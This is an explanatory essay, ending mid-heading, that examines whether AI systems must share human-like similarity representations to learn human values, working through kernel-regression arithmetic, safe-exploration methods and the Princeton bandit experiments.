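# Whether AI systems must represent the world as humans do in order to share human values

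## The claim, its terms and how its wording changed

Value alignment means that an AI system conforms to human values and social norms, including in situations its training did not cover. One line of research links this to how the system represents the world internally. On this view, a machine can learn human values if it compares actions, people and objects much as humans do, but will learn them badly or not at all if it sorts the world into categories foreign to humans.

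The strongest form of the view comes from Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths at Princeton University. In the first version of *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), posted in December 2023, they proposed that human-like representations are "a necessary condition for value alignment". In the November 2024 version, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, they called such representations "helpful".

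Whether human-like representations are called "necessary" or "helpful" matters to how developers train AI systems. If they are necessary, training a system only on whether its answers are acceptable will never be enough, however much of it the developer does. If they are merely helpful, a developer who has a better tool can ignore them.

### What counts as alignment

Researchers have not settled on a definition of value alignment. In practice, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), it means steering a model towards outputs that people approve of. Developers collect human preferences, turn them into a reward function (a rule that scores outputs) and adjust the model until its outputs score well. The paper criticises research on value alignment because it "rarely makes an effort to define values". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) treats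 alignment as a process with no fixed end, in which humans and machines adapt to each other over many rounds in ways that support several competing and changing human values. For Wynn and her co-authors, alignment means that models learn solutions humans find acceptable even though developers imposed few explicit restrictions.

Behavioural alignment is narrower and more tractable than value alignment. It means that a system's outputs or actions agree with those that humans give or accept, over a stated range of situations. A chatbot that refuses all of the thousand harmful requests in a test is behaviourally aligned over those requests, but value alignment also covers requests that nobody thought to try. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that an observer cannot tell from a model's outputs whether it will stay aligned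 or only looks aligned inside a constrained evaluation. An obvious next step is to examine the inside of the system.

### Representations and how to compare them

A representation is the internal state by which a system encodes an input. In a neural network, it may be the pattern of activity in one layer, a long list of numbers. In a person, it is a brain state that nobody can fully measure. Nobody can compare the two directly because, even written as lists of numbers, they would differ in length and no entry in one would correspond to any particular entry in the other.

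Researchers usually get around this by comparing relations between items. Whatever its internal code, a system treats some pairs of items as more alike than others, and a table of those likenesses (a similarity matrix) has the same rows and columns for a person, a monkey and a neural network. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, reduce the procedure to three steps: infer the shape of the hidden representations, pick a metric, and measure over a diverse set of domains. For people, the first step usually means asking someone to rate how alike two items seem, which is called a similarity judgment. The same method can work for a language model. In one of Sucholutsky and Griffiths's illustrations, the prompt gives the computer codes for a red and a purple and requests a rating from 0 to 1, and the sample answer is 0.3. With many models,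 a researcher can instead compute distances between the internal lists of numbers.

These two routes are not quite equivalent, because a rating that a model types out is itself an output. A researcher who relies on it is still inferring the model's internal representations from its behaviour.

Sucholutsky and colleagues, thirty researchers from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, wrote their survey because the three fields kept reinventing this comparison under different names. They break a typical study into five choices: the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from each, the embeddings (the form into which the researcher converts those measurements) and the alignment function that produces a score. Their running example is a 2008 study in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures to monkeys and humans. They recorded activity in the inferotemporal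 cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, with electrodes in the monkeys and a scanner for the humans. They then built a table of distances between pictures for each species and correlated the two tables. The tables agreed even though the raw recordings had almost nothing in common.

Representational alignment is the degree of this agreement. A small case with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Take four actions:

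- A: return a lost wallet
- B: keep a lost wallet
- C: return a borrowed bicycle
- D: keep a borrowed bicycle

Suppose people rate the pairs like this, with 1 for "completely alike":

| People | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

And suppose a language model yields this:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
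|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

The diagonal is useless, because everything is completely like itself. The lower half repeats the upper half. That leaves six numbers per table, one for each pair. Wynn and her co-authors compare such numbers with the Spearman rank correlation, which throws away the sizes and keeps the order. People's order, from most to least alike, is AC, BD, CD, AB, BC, AD. The model's is AB, CD, AC, BD, BC, AD. The pair AB stands fourth for people and first for the model, a difference of 3; AC and BD each differ by 2, CD by 1, and the last two pairs not at all. The squares of these differences add up to 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 18. For n pairs without ties, the formula is

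ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − 108/210, or about 0.49. Identical orders give 1, and exactly reversed orders give −1.

This model scores about halfway between no relation and perfect agreement, even though people group the actions by honesty and the model groups them by object. Each of the two pairs it rates most similar combines an honest act with a dishonest one. The score measures how much the two orders differ, not whether the differences matter morally. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out more generally that similarity measures are built on the assumption that small differences between representations are less important than large ones, which is sometimes false.

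The problem gets worse with more items. Wynn and her co-authors used 50 actions, which makes 1,225 pairs. If a model matches people perfectly except that it encodes one harmful action exactly as it encodes a harmless one, only the 49 pairs involving the harmful action can be wrong. Those are 4% of the total, so the correlation may still be very high.

It is also unclear whose table should count as the human one, because an averaged table of human ratings can hide real disagreement among people. The survey describes work by Thompson and colleagues (2020), who compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. Words for number and kinship had similar neighbours in different languages, but there was much less agreement for natural kinds and common actions, and common actions are a large part of what people judge morally.

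### From "necessary" to "helpful"

Oxygen is necessary for a wood fire because wood cannot burn without it. It is not sufficient, since logs in a room full of oxygen may never catch fire. Dry kindling is helpful because it makes a fire more likely and quicker to start, but people can light one without it.

Claims that something is necessary and claims that it is helpful call for different evidence. A single case of fire without oxygen would refute the claim that oxygen is necessary for fire. No number of fires that started faster with kindling would show that kindling is necessary. Likewise, a study in which systems with more human-like representations learn values better can be strong evidence that such representations help, but it can't show that they are necessary. Because a rank correlation comes in degrees, the claim of necessity also requires either a score below which value alignment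 is impossible or a ceiling on value alignment that rises with the score.

The wording of the Princeton paper's claim changed twice. In the first version, representational alignment is "a necessary condition for value alignment". In the second, it "facilitates" value alignment. In the published version, it is "a helpful (although not sufficient) factor" that contributes to value alignment through safe exploration, which means learning without doing much harm along the way.

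The last wording leaves open whether human-like representations are necessary, so it is not a retraction, though it is easily misread as one. It rules out that such representations are sufficient, but the first version did not include that claim. A factor can be helpful and necessary without being sufficient, as oxygen is for fire. Parts of the old claim also remain elsewhere in the published text. Wynn and colleagues grant that non-human representations may be better for some tasks, but they hold that learning human values "is intrinsically tied to learning things in a human way". They also cite earlier work for the idea that a system may have to model human concepts explicitly before it can infer values from people's behavior.

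The stated goal changed along with the verb. In the 2023 version, human-like representations were needed to conform to human values and norms in general. The published version is about how a system can learn any given person's values quickly and safely from limited feedback. Its experiments are designed to measure speed and damage, and they compare learners whose similarity matrices are more or less human-like. A learner without human-like representations might be slow and clumsy but still arrive at the right values in the end. That would be a counterexample to the 2023 claim, whereas under the published version the slowness and clumsiness would count against the learner.

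Two of the three authors, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, also made the strong claim separately. They write that both highly aligned and highly misaligned models can do well at some abilities, such as learning from very few examples, but that for value alignment "representational alignment is a pre-requisite". Their supporting case studies include the December 2023 paper, so their statement relies on the same evidence and adds no independent support.

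The survey, which Sucholutsky and Griffiths co-wrote with 28 others and first released in October 2023, is more cautious. Its passage on values discusses "representation engineering", a method by Zou and colleagues for finding the dimensions inside a model that are associated with honesty and similar traits, and then adjusting them. Sucholutsky and colleagues take this as a hint that aligning a model's representations with human ones could help with value alignment, at the least as "pre-conditioning for more targeted interventions". They are firmer about behaviour, saying outright that representational alignment is "not a prerequisite for aligned outputs", nor a guarantee of them. Quicksort and bubblesort, for example, work in quite different ways but return the same sorted list.

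That does not strictly contradict the claim of necessity that two of the same people put forward two months later, because behavioural alignment covers a stated range of situations and value alignment extends beyond it. Someone can consistently hold that two systems with different internal workings may agree on every case in a test, and that only the one with human-like workings will keep agreeing with humans afterwards. But the argument then depends entirely on the second claim, which needs its own defence. The sorting programs pose a problem for that claim, because quicksort and bubblesort agree on every list, including those nobody has tried.

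Takahashi (2026) still argues that representations come first, writing in the preprint *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (May 2026, revised in June) that "value alignment stands upon state-representation alignment". Takahashi defines a state representation as a compressed internal summary that keeps what its owner needs in order to predict, evaluate or act on some target. On this account, people can judge an AI's answer as good or bad only after they can process it, which means telling what it is about and which risk or error it raises. In Takahashi's example, a user asks about one bioethical question in three ways: first what would happen if it were their own family, then what would be consistent for institutions, and then what picture of the human being the question assumes. A system that fits a single set of preferences to this user averages three different questions and treats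 the variation as inconsistency.

This sounds like the Princeton claim and differs from it in a way that matters. Takahashi does not want the two parties to hold the same representation. Alignment on this account is "processability, not agreement", and what it takes is a map that carries one party's representation into a form the other can use. Something usually gets lost on the way, and Takahashi suggests a first approximation of how much:

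ΔI = I(T; Y) − I(T̃; Y).

Here Y is the thing being represented, T is the sender's representation of it, T̃ is what the receiver gets after translation, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much you learn about one quantity by knowing another. If ΔI is zero, the receiver has as much information about Y as the sender had, however different the two representations look.

The proposal is so far a theory without supporting measurements. Takahashi concedes that the standard methods of training on human preferences work well wherever alignment of state representations is "already tacitly established". This makes the proposal hard to test, because unless someone can check for that alignment independently, any success of preference training can be attributed to it.

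### Four readings of the claim

"A system must represent the world as humans do" can mean at least four things. The following example shows how they differ. An elderly woman is moving to a small flat, and a robot is clearing out her old house. She does not want to lose her keepsakes. The house contains a grandchild's drawing, a wedding ring and a takeaway menu.

On the *matching reading*, the robot's own similarity structure must resemble the woman's. The robot must treat the drawing as close to the ring and far from the menu, though the drawing and the menu are both sheets of paper. A rank correlation between similarity matrices measures this resemblance, so the matching reading is the natural way to interpret the claim of December 2023.

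The *translation reading* is weaker. It requires only a reliable mapping from the robot's representations to the human concept in which the value is stated. Suppose the robot encodes objects by material, weight and position. It would represent the drawing and the menu as similar and the ring as far from both, so its similarity matrix would correlate poorly with the woman's. But there may still be a rule that reliably picks out the keepsakes from the robot's internal variables, including those in rooms that nobody used to work out the rule. That rule would be the required mapping. Takahashi's position fits this reading. Oddly, the survey's best example does too, because finding the dimension in a model associated with honesty means finding a mapping to a human concept, and it does not require the model's similarity matrix to look human.

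Suppose the woman says, "Throw out all the paper in the desk," having forgotten that the drawing is in there. A robot that is good at spotting keepsakes but doesn't know how she pictures the desk may take her instruction as evidence that this drawing means nothing to her. The *modelling reading* says that the robot must represent how she represents the situation, in this case as a desk full of old bills. It can store that fact in any format, alongside its own, more accurate list of the contents. The remark in the published Princeton paper about explicitly modelling human concepts is closer to this reading. This requirement differs from having a human-like similarity matrix.

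The *distinctions reading*, the weakest, requires the robot to encode every difference between situations that matters to human values. If its camera is so poor that the drawing and the menu produce the same internal state, it will treat them the same way and either keep the menu or bin the drawing. Let f(x) be the robot's internal state for object x and v(x) the correct treatment of x. Whenever v(x) and v(y) differ, f(x) and f(y) must differ too. Otherwise, a rule that acts on f alone cannot get both cases right, except by luck.

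That argument establishes a necessary condition, but one that is very easy to meet. A camera that stores every image in full meets it, and that isn't enough for anyone to trust the camera with the woman's keepsakes. Meeting the condition guarantees that some function maps internal states to correct treatments, but that function might be only an endless list of individual cases. The translation reading also requires the mapping to work on cases that weren't used to build it, which is most of what people want from value alignment.

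Under this measure, the four cannot be ranked from strongest to weakest so that any system with the strongest also has the rest. The model with 49 wrong pairs out of 1,225 may do very well on matching and still fail on distinctions, because the one distinction it misses is between a harmful action and a harmless one. A system that matches human similarities perfectly may still have no information about what this particular woman has forgotten.

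An argument can therefore be sound and still fail to support the claim it was meant to support. Showing that a system cannot respect a moral difference it cannot detect supports only the distinctions reading. Showing that values are stated in human concepts, which the system has to be able to find, supports only the translation reading. To establish "necessary" in the December 2023 sense, an argument has to rule out every system that makes all the right distinctions, translates reliably into human terms and keeps track of how people see things, but has a similarity matrix nothing like ours.

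## How similarity between actions decides what a learner infers about values

The best-developed argument for human-like representations is about generalisation. A teacher can't judge every action a machine might take, so the teacher judges a few and the machine extends those judgments to actions it treats as similar. If it treats the wrong actions as similar, it will apply the judgments to actions they don't fit.

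The actions in Wynn and colleagues' experiments include refusing to pay for a taxi ride and stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Suppose a teacher tells two learners only that both actions are bad. If the first learner groups actions by whether they cheat somebody, it will expect walking out of a café without paying to be bad too. If the second groups actions by setting, it will expect anything that happens in a taxi or a shop to be bad, including paying for a cup of coffee.

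That claim is hard to dispute. To judge how much it proves, it helps to work out how a particular mistaken similarity changes a particular prediction.

### From similarities to predictions

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how alike they are. Over a fixed list of actions, it is a similarity matrix. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) distinguish two properties of a learner that its kernel controls. The learner's support is the set of solutions it can represent, and its inductive biases determine which solutions it treats as likely before it has any data.

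Gaussian process regression is a standard way to turn a kernel and a few known scores into predictions. The learner starts out expecting every action to score around zero, and the kernel fixes which scores should rise and fall together. If two actions have a similarity near 1, a bad score for one makes a bad score for the other likely. If their similarity is 0, one score carries no information about the other. Once some verdicts are in, the prediction for a new action is

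ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

Here y is the list of verdicts so far, K is the table of similarities among the actions already judged, and K* is the list of similarities between the new action and each of those. K* applies the old verdicts to the new action. K⁻¹, the inverse of K, corrects for overlap, so that information shared by two verdicts does not count twice.

The formula uses only the similarities between actions, not the actions themselves. Wynn and colleagues point out that the same is true of two other methods they use, kernel regression and support vector regression. They can therefore give a learner a table of similarity ratings and treat it as the learner's representation.

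### Two old actions and a new one

The smallest useful case in the paper has two judged actions and one new one. Suppose the judged actions are the taxi ride, which scores −2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the stolen quarter, which scores −1. The new action is the café walkout. Every action has similarity σ² to itself. The two judged actions have similarity c_p to each other, and each has similarity c_g to the new one.

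To apply the formula, find two weights a₀ and a₁ that reproduce the known verdicts:

σ²a₀ + c_p a₁ = y₀
c_p a₀ + σ²a₁ = y₁

The prediction for the new action is then c_g(a₀ + a₁). Adding the two equations gives (σ² + c_p)(a₀ + a₁) = y₀ + y₁, and so

ŷ = c_g(y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + c_p).

With σ² = 1, c_p = 0.5 and c_g = 0.75, the prediction is 0.75 × (−3) / 1.5 = −1.5, so the learner expects the walkout to be quite bad. If it sets c_g to 0.1 instead, the prediction is −0.2, which is close to neutral.

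The weights in this example are −2 and 0, which shows what the correction for overlap does. The taxi verdict alone predicts 0.5 × (−2) = −1 for the stolen quarter, which is the score the teacher gave, so the second verdict adds nothing and gets no weight.

### Which errors cost most

Suppose 0.75 and 0.5 are the teacher's own similarities, and the learner gets one of them wrong by 0.3.

| Learner's error | c_g | c_p | Prediction | Distance from −1.5 |
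|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| New–old similarity too low | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Old–old similarity too low | 0.75 | 0.2 | −1.875 | 0.375 |
| Old–old similarity too high | 0.75 | 0.8 | −1.25 | 0.25 |

The new–old similarity matters more because it multiplies the whole prediction. When it is zero, the learner infers nothing about the new action from the old verdicts. The old–old similarity only makes the prediction larger or smaller, and nothing in its permissible range changes the prediction from bad to good. Later experiments by Wynn and colleagues support this for most of the values they tested.

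The comparison is a little unfair, though, because an error in c_g combines two errors: it misplaces the walkout relative to both the taxi ride and the quarter. If the learner gets only the taxi similarity wrong by 0.3, the prediction is off by 0.6. If it gets only the quarter similarity wrong, the prediction doesn't change. The average is 0.3, about the same as for an error in c_p.

The advantage also shrinks as verdicts accumulate. For n old actions, all equally similar to each other and to the new one, the formula becomes

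ŷ = c_g × (sum of the verdicts) / (σ² + (n − 1)c_p).

(Unlike the general formula printed in the paper, this one reduces to the two-action formula when n = 2.) With the same similarities as before, small equal errors in c_g and c_p do equal damage when there are five old actions. When there are six, an error shared by all the similarities between old actions does slightly more damage. A developer who checks only how a system relates new cases to old ones would miss that error.

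### Wrong compared with what?

In the derivation, a learner's error is the difference between its prediction and the teacher's, so a learner with the teacher's kernel has zero error by definition. But the teacher's prediction is also a guess, made by extending two verdicts to a third case, and it can differ from the verdict the teacher would give on that case. Suppose the customer left without paying because the kitchen was on fire. If asked directly about this case, the teacher might score it −0.2. The learner with the "wrong" similarity of 0.1 would then be exactly right, and the learner that copies the teacher's similarities would be off by 1.3.

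*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) measures error against the true function instead. It splits every possible pattern of scores into components, each with a weight that the kernel determines. The more heavily a component is weighted, the fewer examples a learner needs to pick it up. So a task is easy for a given kernel if most of it lies in the heavily weighted components. In one of the paper's tests, a learner needed fewer examples to tell handwritten 0s from 1s than 8s from 9s, as the paper's calculation predicted.

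On this account, a learner needs fewer examples when its kernel fits the values it is learning. Resemblance to a human kernel helps only to the extent that human similarity judgments track human values, and they also track many other things. People may find stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper somewhat similar to paying for coffee, since both involve small sums and a counter. A learner whose kernel ignored such details and grouped actions only by how people judge them morally would be less humanlike, but it would learn those moral judgments from fewer examples.

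The best reply is that learning human values involves many tasks. People disagree, change their minds and care about many things at once, so a system may have to learn thousands of different scorings of the same actions. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) supports this reply with a proof about ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while penalising large weights. After centring and scaling, two representations lead to the same predictions on every possible task only if one is a rotation or mirror image of the other. Neither change affects the similarities between items, so two systems can agree on every task only if their similarities match.

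"Every possible task" includes scoring actions by the number of letters in their descriptions, which is not how anyone judges morality. Agreement on only the scorings that people actually hold is a weaker requirement. The result also depends on the penalty. Without it, learners can still agree if their representations differ by any invertible linear transformation. Stretching one dimension tenfold is such a transformation, and it can drastically change the similarity matrix. The penalty matters most when data are scarce, and a developer can relax it as examples accumulate.

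*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that several common similarity scores measure how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree on average over many tasks. Two systems can therefore have a high score and still disagree badly on the one task that matters.

Rank correlation, the measure used in the Princeton experiments, is looser still. Wynn and colleagues prefer it because similarity tables may use different scales, but the prediction formula depends on the sizes of the similarities, which rank correlation ignores. Suppose a teacher has scored breaking a shop window −1 and giving water to a stray dog +2, and two learners both give these actions a similarity of 0. The new action is breaking a car window to save a dog from the heat. Both learners give it a similarity of 0.8 to the vandalism, but for its similarity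 to helping the stray, one has 0.5 and the other 0.2. Both rank the three pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Yet the first learner predicts −0.8 + 1.0 = +0.2 and judges the rescue right, while the second predicts −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 and judges it wrong.

### Learning quickly and learning at all

Suppose the learner's kernel is bad, but the teacher keeps giving verdicts. If the "new" action is one the teacher has already judged, K* is that action's column in K. Multiplying the column by K⁻¹ picks out the teacher's verdict on that action, which becomes the prediction. Once the teacher has judged every action on a list of 50, the learner reproduces all 50 scores, however strange its similarities are. If the verdicts are noisy, the learner only has to try each action several times and average the results.

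The only condition is that K has an inverse, which every strictly positive definite kernel guarantees. A kernel that encodes a harmful and a harmless action identically fails this condition, because the table then has two identical rows. The distinctions reading rules out this failure. A kernel that gives every action a similarity of 0 to every other meets the condition, and a learner using it only memorizes the value of each action. In simulations by Wynn and colleagues, a baseline without similarity information did better than badly misaligned kernels.

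Memorizing the right answers is not enough, since no list covers everything a system might do. But a learner with the wrong kernel can also do well on larger sets. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) note in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that many kernels are "universal" on a suitably bounded space, meaning that the functions they can represent come as close as you like to any continuous function. A wrong kernel need not slow learning much in the long run either. Wang and Jing (2021) find in *Gaussian process regression* that a learner which assumes a smoother function than the true one can still converge at the best possible rate, provided that its examples cover the space evenly.

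Canatar and colleagues show that if the kernel can't express part of the target, no amount of data will teach that part, and it acts like noise on the rest. This is a failure of support in Wilson and colleagues' sense, whereas the learning argument is about inductive bias. A learner with enough support but biases unlike ours starts from bad guesses and needs more verdicts to correct them.

It may also stop having those biases. The derivation keeps the kernel fixed while the learner collects verdicts, but people's kernels can change as they learn. Wilson and colleagues asked 20 participants to continue a series of curves, and repeated the first curve at the end. By then, a different kernel best described their answers, and they answered more confidently. Neural networks of ordinary size also change their representations as they train. Canatar and colleagues study fixed kernels because they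 describe certain idealised networks of infinite width. So a system that starts out judging similarity differently from humans might learn more useful similarities from the verdicts, but a theory with a fixed kernel can't predict how often that would happen.

By this argument, a kernel poorly suited to human values makes learning them slower, sometimes so slow that no realistic number of verdicts would be enough. The December 2023 claim that human-like representations are necessary doesn't follow from it.

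### The price of trying things

The learning argument is strongest when the learner finds out that an action is terrible by doing it, because slow learning then causes harm. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that in sufficiently difficult environments, agents that are sure to become optimal in the limit will end up destroyed or incapacitated by their own exploration. A guarantee of eventual optimality is worth little to such an agent or to people its exploration could harm.

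Not all wrong similarities are equally dangerous. Gaussian process regression also produces a variance, which measures how unsure the learner is:

variance = σ² − K*ᵀ K⁻¹ K*.

For the café walkout with c_g = 0.75, the variance is 0.25, and the learner puts the chance that the action is bad at 99.9%. With c_g = 0.1, the variance is 0.99, barely below its starting value of 1, and the chance is 58%. This second learner has barely learned that the walkout is bad, but its high variance reflects how little relevant evidence it has, so a cautious rule for choosing actions would still stop it from walking out. Now suppose a learner wrongly gives a harmful action a similarity of 0.75 to each of two praised actions, which have scores of +2 and +1 and, as before, a similarity of 0.5 to each other. It predicts a score of +1.5 for the harmful action and puts the chance that it is bad at about 0.1%. The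 cautious rule would not prevent this action, because the false similarity has removed the uncertainty that would trigger the rule.

Engineers face the same problem when they tune robots or medical devices by trial and error. The SafeOpt family of algorithms starts from a few inputs known to be safe and tries only those it can certify as safe using kernel-based predictions. When Fiedler and colleagues gave such an algorithm the right kernel and settings, it never tried an unsafe input. Safety violations occurred in 13.38% of 10,000 runs on the same test function when they kept the kernel but entered 2.5 instead of 10 for the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness that depends on the kernel. A wrong kernel also voids the safety guarantee, but it doesn't necessarily cause violations. The algorithm in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) stayed safe in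 a test with kernels that differed from the true one.

Even so, a learner can limit how often it acts unsafely without a human-like kernel, which weakens the case that learning values safely requires one. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes a method that adjusts the learner's caution according to its past mistakes. This keeps the share of unsafe trials below a chosen limit even if the kernel is wrong. However, the limit cannot be zero, and it applies to how often the learner does something unsafe, not to how bad the result is, so a 1% rate that is acceptable for minor harms may be unacceptable for severe ones.

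Fiedler and colleagues go further and guarantee no unsafe trials at all, whatever the kernel. Their learner tries a new input x only if

y − E − L × d(x′, x) ≥ h,

where y is the measured score of an input x′ that it has already tried, E is the largest possible measurement error, d is the distance between the two inputs, L is a known limit on how fast scores can change with distance, and h is the safety threshold. The kernel now affects only which of the permitted inputs the learner tries next. In their main comparison, this algorithm also found better solutions than the SafeOpt version with a correct kernel.

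The method still relies on similarity, now measured by the distance d instead of the kernel. Take an action with a score of 2, a threshold of 0 and no measurement error. If L is 4, the learner may try anything within a distance of 0.5 of that action. But if its representation places an atrocity with a score of −3 only 0.1 away, L has to be at least 50, and the permitted distance falls to 0.04. The learner stays safe but can try very little. If the developer doesn't know about the atrocity and leaves L at 4, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

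To learn safely and still make progress, then, this learner needs a representation that puts enough distance between actions that people judge very differently, and a developer who knows how much is enough. This is stricter than the distinctions reading, which requires only that the two actions differ somehow. It is still much weaker than the matching reading, because the learner doesn't have to agree with people about which harmless actions resemble each other.

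## Experiments on learning human value judgments

In theory, if the similarities a learner computes between actions fit human values badly, it learns those values slowly and does more harm along the way. How slowly it learns depends on the similarities that real systems compute and on what people think of real actions. Wynn and colleagues measured both in 2023 and 2024, using language models that newer ones have since replaced.

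The task is a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, with 50 actions in place of the machines. In each round, the learner sees ten actions drawn at random and picks one. It receives a score for how good people think that action is, with some random noise added, and updates its predictions before the next round.

The learner chooses actions by Thompson sampling. For each of the ten actions, it draws one plausible score from its current beliefs, then takes the action with the highest draw. Draws for an unfamiliar action vary widely, so the learner eventually tries it. This is close to the opposite of the cautious rule in the café example, which avoids actions the learner knows little about, so ignorance causes more harm in these experiments than it has to.

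As in the derivation, the learner can't revise its similarities. Wynn and colleagues kept them fixed so that any difference in performance would come from the similarities themselves.

### Simulations with the answers built in

The work began with simulations that involved no people and no real actions. Wynn and colleagues gave each of the 50 actions a random morality score m between −3 and 3. They then computed the similarity of every pair from those scores:

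similarity of i and j = 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|.

Two actions with equal scores have a similarity of 6, and the worst and best possible actions have a similarity of 0. A learner with the table of these similarities counted as perfectly aligned. To make less aligned learners, the researchers replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones, recomputed the table and measured its rank correlation with the original.

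Over more than 2,300 runs, learners with better-aligned tables did better on every measure. For support vector regression, alignment had a correlation of 0.750 with mean reward and −0.798 with the number of immoral actions. For Gaussian process regression, the correlations were 0.647 and −0.696. Better-aligned learners also needed fewer rounds before they chose the best available action five times in a row.

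These are strong correlations, but they were close to guaranteed. Say a Gaussian process learner with the perfect table has received two noise-free verdicts, one on the worst action (−3) and one on the best (+3). The new action is walking a neighbour's dog, with a true score of 1. By the formula above, its similarity is 2 to the worst action and 4 to the best. The two judged actions have no similarity to each other, so the prediction is

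(2 × (−3) + 4 × 3) / 6 = 1,

which is exactly right. That is no accident of the numbers. An action with score m has similarities of 3 − m and 3 + m to the two judged actions, and

((3 − m) × (−3) + (3 + m) × 3) / 6 = m.

After two verdicts, this learner can determine the scores of the other 48 actions. The learners in the simulations received noisy rewards and needed more feedback, but the table they started with still contained the answers, so lowering a learner's alignment meant giving it wrong answers.

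Researchers on kernel methods had studied this relation for two decades. *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2001) defined a measure of how well a kernel agrees with the task a system is learning. *Optimizing Kernel Alignment over Combinations of Kernel* (Kandola, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, 2002) gave theoretical and experimental evidence that raising this agreement lowers a classifier's error on new cases. The "perfectly aligned" table in the simulations is in effect what *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) calls a "target kernel", a kernel derived from the correct labels.

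The simulations confirm that values are easier to learn when the similarities fit them. They can't show that the similarities have to be human, because they don't vary likeness to human judgments separately from fit to the values. Real people's similarity judgments, by contrast, reflect much more than moral scores.

### Real actions and real ratings

The later experiments avoid the worst of this problem by collecting similarity and value judgments in separate surveys. Wynn and colleagues took 50 situations from the justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral scenarios, and rewrote them as actions. One action is to stop bringing wine to a friend's board game nights because he has admitted he is a recovering alcoholic. Another is to demand a private jet from your community because there were no successful robberies in your ten years as a watch guard.

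In the published version, 200 people rated how similar the actions are, and each pair received more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100, with 20 people for each of ten "human values". Several of these values are moral in the usual sense, such as fairness, honesty and compassion, but others are not, such as how enjoyable or difficult an action is and how much it would raise someone's popularity or social status. An action counts as "bad" if its average rating is below 50, so easy actions count as "bad" in the difficulty task.

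The language models supplied only similarities. Most were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and the researchers computed the distances between those lists. They asked the GPT models for similarity ratings instead. A simple kernel-based learner used each model's table of similarities in the bandit task. In this part of the work, the results for "GPT-4" measure how well that learner did with GPT-4's ratings as its kernel.

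None of the 20 models was closely aligned with people. Alignment with the human table ranged from 0.063, for two of the embedding models, to 0.396, for GPT-4. The invented model in the wallet and bicycle example, which grouped actions by object and ignored honesty, scored higher, at 0.49.

An earlier version of the paper tested morality only. Across the models, the correlation between alignment and mean reward was 0.241, and between alignment and immoral actions −0.307. When the researchers instead corrupted the human table step by step, as in the simulations, the correlations strengthened to 0.893 and −0.892. Part of this gap arises because corruption produces every level of alignment, while the real models all have alignment below 0.4. Real models also differ from people in many ways at once, and some of those differences may not matter for morality, whereas random corruption destroys useful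 similarities along with useless ones.

The published version adds a second phase, in which a learner that has received feedback on some of the actions must choose among actions it has never tried. This test is more interesting because a learner can't pass it by memorising scores. The table gives the rank correlations between a model's alignment and the learner's performance on these new actions. "Old–new only" means that the alignment score counts only similarities between a new action and an old one.

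| Value | Mean reward, all pairs | Mean reward, old–new only | Bad actions, old–new only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.631 | 0.770 | −0.774 |
| Integrity | 0.610 | 0.771 | −0.692 |
| Loyalty | 0.598 | 0.747 | −0.714 |
| Social status | 0.550 | 0.732 | −0.775 |
| Compassion | 0.533 | 0.691 | −0.671 |
| Popularity | 0.453 | 0.623 | −0.712 |
| Honesty | 0.405 | 0.601 | −0.528 |
| Fairness | 0.353 | 0.573 | −0.580 |
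| Enjoyability | 0.225 | 0.496 | −0.483 |
| Difficulty | −0.241 | −0.063 | 0.070 |

For nine of the ten values, models with more human-like similarities performed better. The old–new similarities predicted success better than the full table, as Wynn and colleagues expected from the derivation. This is the paper's best evidence that human-like similarities help.

The significance tests overstate the strength of this evidence. The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of these correlations, but the correlations are based on only 20 models, 13 of them from the same software library. In the earlier version, even the correlation of 0.241 had a p-value below 0.0001. With around 20 independent data points, that p-value would have been about 0.3, so the test must have counted repeated runs of the same models as separate evidence. A correlation of 0.631 would still be significant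 across 20 models, but with a much larger p-value than reported.

A model that understands text well will probably produce similarities that are both more human-like and more useful for predicting moral ratings. GPT-4 has the highest alignment of the 20 models, and Doc2Vec, a much older and cruder method, is one of the two lowest. A correlation across such models therefore can't show whether predictions were better because the similarities were more human-like or because the models understood text better.

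The wording of the actions may have helped too. Of the 50 descriptions, 14 begin with "Demand" and 9 with "Refuse", and most of the demands are unreasonable. A model that used little more than the first word could partly predict which actions people dislike.

### Where the pattern breaks

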